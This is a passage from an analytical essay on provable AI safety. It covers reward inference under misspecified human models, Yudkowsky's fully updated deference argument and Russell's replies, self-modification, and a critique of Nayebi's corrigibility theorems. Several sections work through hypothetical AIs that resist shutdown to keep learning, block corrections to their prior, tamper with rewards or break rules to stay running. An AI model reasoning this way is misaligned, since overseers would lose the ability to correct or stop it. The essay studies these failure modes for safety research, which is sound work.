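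The objection weakens the claim that the sensible explanation must be more complex, but the backwards explanation is still about as simple as the sensible one. Someone who only wants to predict the owner's behaviour can use any row of the table, but a robot that acts for her has to choose the right one.

People attribute wants and mistakes to each other every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. A designer can build these into the machine. The noisily rational human of the earlier theorems is one example. It assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, which is enough to exclude the tea lover who errs on 90 percent of mornings. The result does not rule out machines that learn what people want, but they cannot learn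 it from behaviour alone, and nobody can confirm the assumptions by observing more behaviour.

Economists who estimate preferences from choices have the same difficulty. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with the wrong restrictions can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The paper also notes that some predictions about new situations hold up even when the rewards are uncertain.

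Researchers have tried weaker assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, biases included, and inferred the reward at the same time. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a trainable planner is less accurate than an exact one, and the lost accuracy hurt the results far more than learning the biases helped. The paper recommends combining data with what is already known about human biases.

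Russell and three colleagues consider people who are still learning how to get what they want, so their early choices are poor evidence of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

All this work assumes that there is a reward function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued some human values are, then no prior over single utility functions, however broad, includes the truth.

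### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so a useful guarantee would have to hold even when the model is slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains a pessimistic result and a hopeful one.

The pessimistic result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the machine's model predicts but whose real reward is very different from the one the machine infers. The example is contrived, because this human departs from the model at precisely the actions the machine happens to have recorded.

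Their hopeful result excludes such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*, a condition that makes behaviour change smoothly with preferences. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make her switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is then at most (2/c) × D, where D is the average difference between real and assumed behaviour, measured by KL divergence, and c is larger when behaviour reveals preferences more sharply. Halving D halves this limit on the error, so work on better models of people will be worthwhile. In simple navigation tasks and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. The same was true of a bias they derived from real human demonstrations.

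Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for coffee are numerically close, but a robot would bring coffee under the first and avoid it under the second. Rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order. With it, they conclude that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They also object that nobody has established whether log-concavity usually holds.

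More importantly for provable benefit, Hong and colleagues concede that they can't limit how much worse the machine will perform without knowing where it will operate, because some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and the true reward. Their theorem therefore limits the error in the machine's estimate of what the human wants, but not the harm that may follow when the machine acts on that estimate, as with Russell's coffee-spilling robot.

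### Fully updated deference

A machine might still be safe with a bad model if its uncertainty kept it willing to be stopped. Yudkowsky's argument about *fully updated deference* is that uncertainty offers no lasting protection of this kind. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on a website about mathematics and AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped to create, begins with the case in favour of uncertainty:

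1. The AI wants to maximise the true utility function, but it has three candidates, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with probability one third. No single outcome is close to ideal for all three.
2. It believes that people's behaviour depends on which candidate is true, and that people left in charge would do fairly well by that candidate.
3. It starts to pursue U₁, and people reach for the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence against U₁, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each.

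Suppose the best outcome for the true candidate is worth 1. The AI expects 0.5 whether it gambles on U₂ or U₃ or compromises between them. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want, which it expects to be worth 0.7. It therefore shuts down, because people know which goal is right, even though it thinks they are less capable than it is.

The argument then adds an option that this list left out:

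| The AI's choice | Value it expects |
|---|---|
| Gamble on U₂ or U₃ | 0.5 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave people in control | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is true, then pursue it | 0.95 |

The AI now resists shutdown because it values people for what they know and expects to get that knowledge by observing them. If a failed attempt would leave it no worse off than shutting down at once, even a small chance of success makes resistance worthwhile. The AI has a reason to protect itself even before it has learned anything, as long as it can foresee that it will learn.

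Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more. But in the original argument, the AI deferred because people's behaviour depends on the true utility function. If the AI believes this, it can learn by watching them, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to think their choices will serve the true function, and so no reason to defer. Uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't help either, because the AI then acts as if its goal were fixed. According to *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an agent also quickly comes to expect less further learning, and becomes less cautious as a result.

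### Where the learning ends

Nothing so far shows that the AI does harm. Let T be the utility function it will have after taking in all the evidence it can get, and V what people really want. If T is the same as V, people get 0.95 instead of 0.7, and the AI was right to stop them from pressing the button. If T is different, the AI still calculates 0.95, but people may get nothing. The conclusion that people should worry therefore depends on the further premise that T will differ from V in ways that matter.

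Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI that has somehow learned to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips, so its only reason to consult people is to learn the colour. Once they tell it that the colour is red, it has no more use for them.

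On Arbital, Yudkowsky supports the premise with a judgment about the state of research. He expects T to be very far from V for any prior that anyone knows how to write down, and he wrote that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for a better prior had been rejected at once. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives this some support by showing that even complete evidence about behaviour can leave very different goals possible. But it doesn't show that a prior with sensible assumptions about people must lead to a T far from V. Arbital grants that if someone found a prior that reliably led to V, the AI's designers could tell it to improve itself at any speed.

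### Russell's replies

Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the argument. Russell replied that the AI in the example is completely certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its prior gave every acceptable objective a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain.

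Russell's "only" is also too strong because a bad model of behaviour can mislead a machine even when its prior includes the truth. If a robot thinks a raised hand means "yes" but its owner raises a hand to mean "no", every such gesture makes the robot more confident of the wrong answer, and the probability it gives to the right one falls towards zero.

They also disagreed about small errors. Alexander had suggested that the argument applies even if the AI's final objective is only 0.1 percent different from the human's. Russell replied that if "0.1 percent different" means that people get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, this is "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". He is right on that definition, but it measures the error by its result, so it leaves open the question he raised in 2015 of whether a small mistake in a learned objective will still have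 a small result once a powerful machine pursues it.

His reply about the off switch is that staying on and learning is itself an action, so the machine can announce that it plans to do this and let the human decide. By Theorem 1, the machine does at least as well by announcing the plan as by going ahead without asking. He sees no problem with the machine staying on if that is guaranteed to be harmless.

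This is correct if the machine trusts people to judge the plan, because it would then take an order to shut down as proof that the plan was not worth 0.95. Yudkowsky's AI instead thinks that people know something about the true goal but would be making a mistake worth 0.25 if they shut it down. His argument therefore applies to the more realistic machine that believes people can be wrong. It doesn't refute Theorem 1, which assumes that the human never makes mistakes.

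Alexander had also complained that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because someone still has to write the rule by which the machine learns what people want. Russell compared this to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is progress even though it doesn't produce any digits. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that this doesn't help with shutdown, because people would be unable to stop an AI with an imperfect rule, which is the only kind they would need to stop.

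They also disagreed about whether the argument describes machines that anyone knows how to build. Alexander had written that deep learning has no natural place to insert uncertainty about a goal. Russell pointed out that AlphaZero combines a neural network with old-fashioned search. AssistanceZero has since used that combination to play an assistance game, which supports Russell's point. But its goal was a blueprint for an arrangement of blocks, and Yudkowsky's doubt was about goals in the world outside the training environment, which the machine can observe only through its sensors.

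### Is this only misspecification again?

Another reply is that fully updated deference adds nothing to the problem of a wrong prior. Suppose people really do want U₁, U₂ or U₃, and the AI refuses to shut down because it believes shutdown would be worse for them. If the AI is right, people are mistaken to press the button and benefit when it resists. If the AI is wrong, it has made an error about the world, and a more capable AI should make fewer such errors. The danger therefore comes from a wrong prior or poor judgment, which are dangerous in any design.

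The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah takes a similar view in a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*. He doesn't find the argument about deference very compelling, and his doubts are about whether anyone can supply the right prior and make the reasoning work. If those problems were solved, he would be content with an AI that prevented people from shutting it down, since it would be "aligned but not corrigible". He also says the AI wouldn't have to learn everything. A household robot, for example, doesn't need to find the best cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

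This reply is right about where the danger comes from, but it overstates how much greater capability helps. A more capable AI will better predict what people do and what its actions will cause, but it will not discover that its prior left out cocoa, because judged by that prior it has made no mistake. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty within the prior gives people little protection if the prior is wrong.

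Both sides can therefore accept that a machine doesn't need to keep deferring to people if its learning leads to the right goal, but may stop deferring when they most need it to if its learning leads to the wrong one. They disagree about how likely the wrong goal is. Russell expects a broad prior and steady evidence to bring the machine close enough to the right goal. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people can now state to lead to the wrong one, with fatal results. Neither has a theorem about real human preferences that would settle the disagreement.

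It is also uncertain how soon a machine would run out of things to learn. People's tastes and circumstances change, so an assistant might always have some reason to consult them. But the expected benefit of consulting them has to exceed what the machine expects to gain by acting alone, which was 0.25 in the example above. A machine that people can easily switch off, and that expects to lose by resisting, may defer for much longer than the argument implies, though because its power is limited and not because it is uncertain.

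Designers could use that period to look for mistakes. They could let a weaker system learn from the evidence, examine the preferences it arrives at, and only then put them into a machine that could resist correction. The cocoa drinker would probably notice that cocoa was missing from the list. But someone inspecting a much larger model would have to notice a missing value without being told what it was, and might have no reason to think of it until the machine faced a choice where that value mattered.

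## Whether the guarantee survives self-modification

A wrong prior would be less dangerous if people could replace it once they noticed the mistake. But a capable machine might change its own program, stop others from changing it, or build another machine to do its work. These possibilities raise Yudkowsky's original question of whether an AI keeps its goal as it rewrites itself.

### A player that cannot change

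In the 2016 definition of an assistance game, the robot's actions affect only the state of the world. They cannot change the reward function, the set of possible preferences or the prior, which are fixed parts of the game. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot also cannot modify itself: none of its three moves changes what it is rewarded for or how it chooses, and it pursues the human's utility "by design".

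Even if the game treated the robot's program as part of the world, the robot's policy would still determine every move, whatever the rewritten program contained. To represent a real rewrite, the game has to include a prediction of what the new program will do.

Suppose Robbie can carry on working, which is worth 50 to Harriet, or build a more capable successor and retire. A successor that serves Harriet would be worth 80 to her, and one with some other goal would be worth −100. If p is the probability that the successor serves her, Robbie should build it only if 80p − 100(1 − p) is more than 50, which requires p to be above 5/6. The basic argument that Harriet is better off still works, because an extra option can't lower the best achievable payoff. But it now assumes that Robbie has the right value of p, which a proof of goal stability is meant to provide.

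The theorems also assume a player that already solves its game perfectly. Such a player might benefit from a second pair of arms, but not from better reasoning. A machine has a reason to rewrite its reasoning only if that reasoning is imperfect, in which case the theorems don't apply to it.

### Robbie Mark II

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) discusses self-improvement in about two pages. In his example, the robot Robbie Mark I knows Harriet's preferences perfectly but has limited abilities, so it builds Mark II. Her preferences will be better satisfied if Mark II knows them too, so Mark I has a reason to pass them on. If Mark I is uncertain about her preferences, it should pass on that uncertainty. "So perhaps explosions are safe after all," Russell writes, meaning intelligence explosions, in which each machine designs a better one. He then raises two difficulties.

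One problem is that Mark I can't easily predict what a more advanced machine will do. The Löbian obstacle is a precise version of this problem for machines that require proof. In the example above, Mark I can't find p by working through everything Mark II might do.

The other difficulty, which Russell considers more serious, is that there is no clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seems to have the purpose of winning. But when it calculates that its opponent has a winning strategy, it picks moves more or less at random instead of trying to set a trap. It also makes mistakes in positions that are too hard to calculate. Its behaviour might be identical to that of a machine whose purpose is to give its opponent an exciting game. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning in training, but the training produced only a good approximation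 to a player that wins.

The same could be true of Mark I. If training has left it with an approximation to Harriet's preferences, it has just as much reason to pass that approximation on. Russell concludes that arguments beginning "suppose that robot R has purpose P" can guide intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines. His conclusion also counts against applying the assistance-game theorems to real machines, since they begin by supposing that the robot's purpose is to maximise the human's payoff.

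### What the robot would protect

An ideal assistance-game player with power over its own program would not edit its reward model just to make it easier to satisfy. Suppose Robbie could edit its model so that every hotel counted as perfect. After the edit, Robbie would be satisfied with any booking. But Robbie judges the edit beforehand by what Harriet would get, expects her to get worse hotels, and leaves the model alone. This is Omohundro's argument about goal protection, and here it benefits Harriet.

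Russell makes a related argument about wireheading. A sufficiently capable machine built to maximise a reward signal will try to control the signal or the people who supply it. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence of what Harriet wants, so a robot that presses its own approval button learns nothing and loses a source of information. This is an advantage of the design, provided that the robot's payoff is Harriet's and it treats the button as evidence.

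Protecting the prior is less clearly good. In the earlier example, the cocoa drinker's robot allowed only for coffee and tea, and became practically certain that she preferred tea after she chose tea on 60 mornings and coffee on 40. She now asks a technician to install a prior that gives all three drinks equal probability, and to rerun the inference on the same evidence. If the new model assumes that a cocoa drinker offered only coffee and tea picks each half the time, those hundred mornings favour cocoa over tea by about four trillion to one, and the new version of the robot will bring her cocoa.

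If her favourite drink is worth 10 and any other is worth 2, the change raises her payoff from 2 to 10. But the present robot gives cocoa no chance of being her favourite, so it expects the change to lower her payoff from 10 to 2 and has a reason to stop the technician. The off-switch theorem doesn't help, because under it the robot has a positive incentive to ask her only if stopping the technician might be bad for her. The robot rules that out, since even if she turned out to prefer coffee, tea and cocoa would each be worth 2.

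Yudkowsky makes this point in general terms on Arbital. By default, an AI with an uncertain goal will resist changes to the rule it uses to learn that goal if the new rule would lead to a different result, just as an AI with a fixed goal resists changes to the goal.

Before the first breakfast, the robot would see almost no harm in the technician's work. It would expect the owner to prefer coffee or tea, and would expect to learn this within a few weeks even with the wider prior, after serving a few unwanted cups of cocoa. If stopping the technician would be worse than serving those cups, the robot would let the change go ahead. People can therefore replace a prior most easily before the machine has learned much from it, which is also when they have had the least chance to see what is wrong with it.

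The same motive is useful when the existing prior is better than its replacement. The robot would also stop a coffee company from installing a prior under which everyone loves coffee, or a careless programmer from introducing Carey's sign error. It evaluates every proposed prior using its current one, so it can't tell a repair from an attack if the repair adds a possibility that its current prior rules out.

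One remedy is to let the machine expand its own prior, without a technician. Russell suggests that when Harriet's decisions make no sense in terms of the attributes Robbie knows about, Robbie could infer that an unknown attribute matters and try to work out what it is. He knew of no working examples. Rohin Shah, reviewing the book in the Alignment Newsletter, describes a version in which the machine starts with simple hypotheses and adds others when those fail to explain the data. He thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation, and he finds it unclear how it would handle preferences that change over time. The rule for adding hypotheses would also become the fixed part, and the machine would have the usual reason to protect it.

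Yudkowsky also considers a machine that believes its way of learning may be so flawed that it will reach the wrong answer even after allowing for the flaw. He compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Choosing either city then gives him a reason to have chosen the other. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, and Yudkowsky suggests them as a possible starting point for research but does not propose a design.

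### The machine as part of the world

Suppose researchers proved that a machine's learning algorithms could change its program only in harmless ways. Russell argues that this would not be enough, because the machine might still persuade people to perform "brain surgery" on it.

He imagines a more intelligent AlphaGo that wonders where its opponent's moves come from. It works out the laws governing the computer it runs on and infers that other beings exist outside the game. It then communicates with them by arranging stones in patterns, and eventually persuades them to reprogram its reward signal. As with the robot arm and the game console, a proof about the code would not prevent this.

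When a safety proof fails, Russell advises researchers to improve the design, for example by making sure that the machine has no incentive to modify critical parts of its code. He warns them not to repair the proof by assuming that the code stays fixed. The assistance-game theorems implicitly assume this, because they give the robot no action that could change its code. The argument that Robbie would protect its reward model is closer to what Russell recommends, but the cocoa example shows that the same incentive can keep a mistake in place.

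### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, does address successors. Nayebi aims to meet five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: an agent should shut down when told to, not prevent its shutdown, not seek its shutdown, build only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

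Nayebi doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain about what people want. He gives it five separate utilities, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: 1 for proposing an action and waiting for a reply, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
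4. Low impact: a penalty for changing a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact.
5. The task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises the weighted sum. Suppose the first four weights are 10, 5, 4 and 3, and the fifth is so small that the task hardly affects the total. An agent that waits but lies and has the greatest possible impact scores 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. One that acts without asking but is otherwise perfect scores −10 + 4 = −6. Waiting is therefore better however the agent does on everything else. Nayebi's first theorem is that, with suitable gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round off-switch game always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and pursues the task only within those limits.

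This holds no matter how often the human makes mistakes or what each side can see, so it covers cases where the earlier deference results fail. It would also help the cocoa drinker, because a robot that always waits lets her switch it off, however certain it is about the tea, and a technician can then replace its prior.

However, the conclusion that the agent waits is close to the premise that its designers reward waiting above everything else. The proof also assumes that the agent can always find a true message with no impact. There may be no such message if carrying out the task would change one of the measures. An agent that ranks low impact above its task might then do best by choosing true statements that make the human less likely to approve.

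### Many rounds and many copies

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to a series of rounds and adds an action that creates new agents. The theorem meets the requirement about successors by definition, because every new agent receives the same five utilities. The proof doesn't cover whether the original agent would prefer a different kind of successor, or could make one by writing an ordinary program. The guarantee also applies only to the original agent's failures, so if that agent makes a thousand copies, the theorem puts no limit on the chance that one of them fails.

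Playing for many rounds causes another problem. With the weights above, a perfect round earns 10 + 4 = 14 points and the worst possible round earns −22, a difference of 36. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, a long future of perfect rounds is worth about 126 points. An agent that expects to be shut down would therefore gain by breaking every rule in one round, if this kept it running to defer in every later round. The coffee robot had the same reason to disable its switch, although this agent's goal is to earn points for deference.

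The theorem avoids this by requiring the agent to discount the future heavily. Here γ is how much the next round counts relative to the present one, and ε₀ is the most that later rounds can change the total. The paper's conditions require every safety margin to exceed ε₀, and Nayebi states that if γ is below one third, designers can ensure this by raising the weights.

But the weights must stay in order. The fourth has to exceed ε₀, so the second and third must as well, and the conditions then force the first above 2ε₀, so the four weights add up to more than 5ε₀. Since ε₀ is at least 2γ/(1 − γ) times that sum, the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/11. For larger values of γ, the paper suggests clipping the rewards to limit their size. But clipping every round equally also shrinks the safety margins, and it can't satisfy the conditions once γ reaches one half.

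At γ = 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 percent of the same reward now, so the agent could hardly plan even a simple task that takes several rounds.

### How much error the theorem allows

The third theorem also allows for an agent that has learned its utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly. In the post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi describes the resulting chance of failure as growing linearly with the error. This is correct for a fixed number of rounds, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With the weights above and γ = 1/20, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 330,000 times the error over five rounds, and about a trillion times the error over ten.

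Better algebra would not remove this growth, because the theorem lets the agent fall short of the best discounted total by a small amount. At γ = 1/20, a violation in the tenth round reduces that total by about 500 billion times less than the same violation in the first, so even a tiny allowance allows serious misbehaviour in later rounds.

The error also has to be small for every possible history. The paper's abstract refers to mean squared error, an average that can be low even if a learned utility is badly wrong in a few rare situations. The paper treats the remaining task, learning each utility accurately, as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but ordinary accuracy tests don't establish this worst-case limit.

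Two further parts of the theorem are weaker than they appear:

- To show that the human benefits over many rounds, the paper requires the expected task reward to be at least B after every safe history. But B is the largest reward possible, so the condition holds only if every safe history earns the maximum, and even then the permitted error is zero. The paper's one-round result on human benefit doesn't have this problem.

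- The paper measures lost human control on a scale from 0 to 1, and proves that, if the agent commits no violations, the probability of high values is below 1. For values above 0.9, the limit is about 96 percent over ten rounds and 99.6 percent over a hundred.

Another objection, from a commenter on Nayebi's post, is that if an agent ranks its priorities strictly and is uncertain about the world, some action will nearly always improve the first priority by a minute amount, so the agent will never consider the others. The weights in the theorems avoid this by letting an agent accept a minute risk to a higher priority in exchange for a large gain on a lower one, but strict ranking was supposed to prevent that kind of trade.

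Nayebi replied that the first four utilities each assess a single step, and that only the task utility covers future steps. An agent built that way would have no reason to avoid being switched off to earn more utility from deference. But the agent in the third theorem maximises the discounted sum of all five utilities. The commenter accepted that the formalism achieves its aim, and thought the challenge was to build an actual AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

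### When someone else rewrites the agent

Nayebi also considers reward tampering. He proves that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can meet all five requirements in every one of a class of environments that include an action permanently replacing all later rewards with a large constant. But his own agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which is also a single number, so a large enough constant would give it an incentive to tamper too. His multi-round theorem leaves this action out, much as the assistance-game theorems do.

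He accepts that an attacker might overwrite the five utilities. No general method could then check whether the agent is safe. An agent could run any program and do something catastrophic only if the program halts, so a checker that worked for every agent would also decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The original designer may have a proof about one agent, but it no longer applies once an attacker has changed the code.

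Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether an agent's chance of misbehaving within a fixed number of steps is exactly zero. The test in the proof runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated failure rate is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaves on one run in ten would usually pass. Better sampling can't make the test exact in general. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its chance of misbehaving is zero only if no values make the formula true, and deciding that is NP-hard. Repeated testing can still put an upper limit on the failure rate.

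### What a combined theorem would need

Of these lines of work, only the tiling research tries to derive goal stability from an agent's own reasoning. It has done so for idealised agents with a given goal, whether that goal is good or bad. The assistance-game theorems connect the machine's goal to a person's welfare, but they assume that the goal, the prior and the method of choosing stay the same. Nayebi's theorems derive deference from the agent's utilities and impose a rule that those utilities be inherited. None of the three covers a machine that persuades people to change it.

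A theorem that combined the first two would show that an imperfect Mark I, reasoning about a successor it can't fully predict, would build a Mark II that still serves Harriet. An assistance-game player with a fixed model of the human maximises expected utility, so the tiling results that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 for some expected-utility maximisers are a natural place to start. But a theorem that guaranteed only that Mark II inherits Mark I's prior would hold even if that prior left out cocoa.
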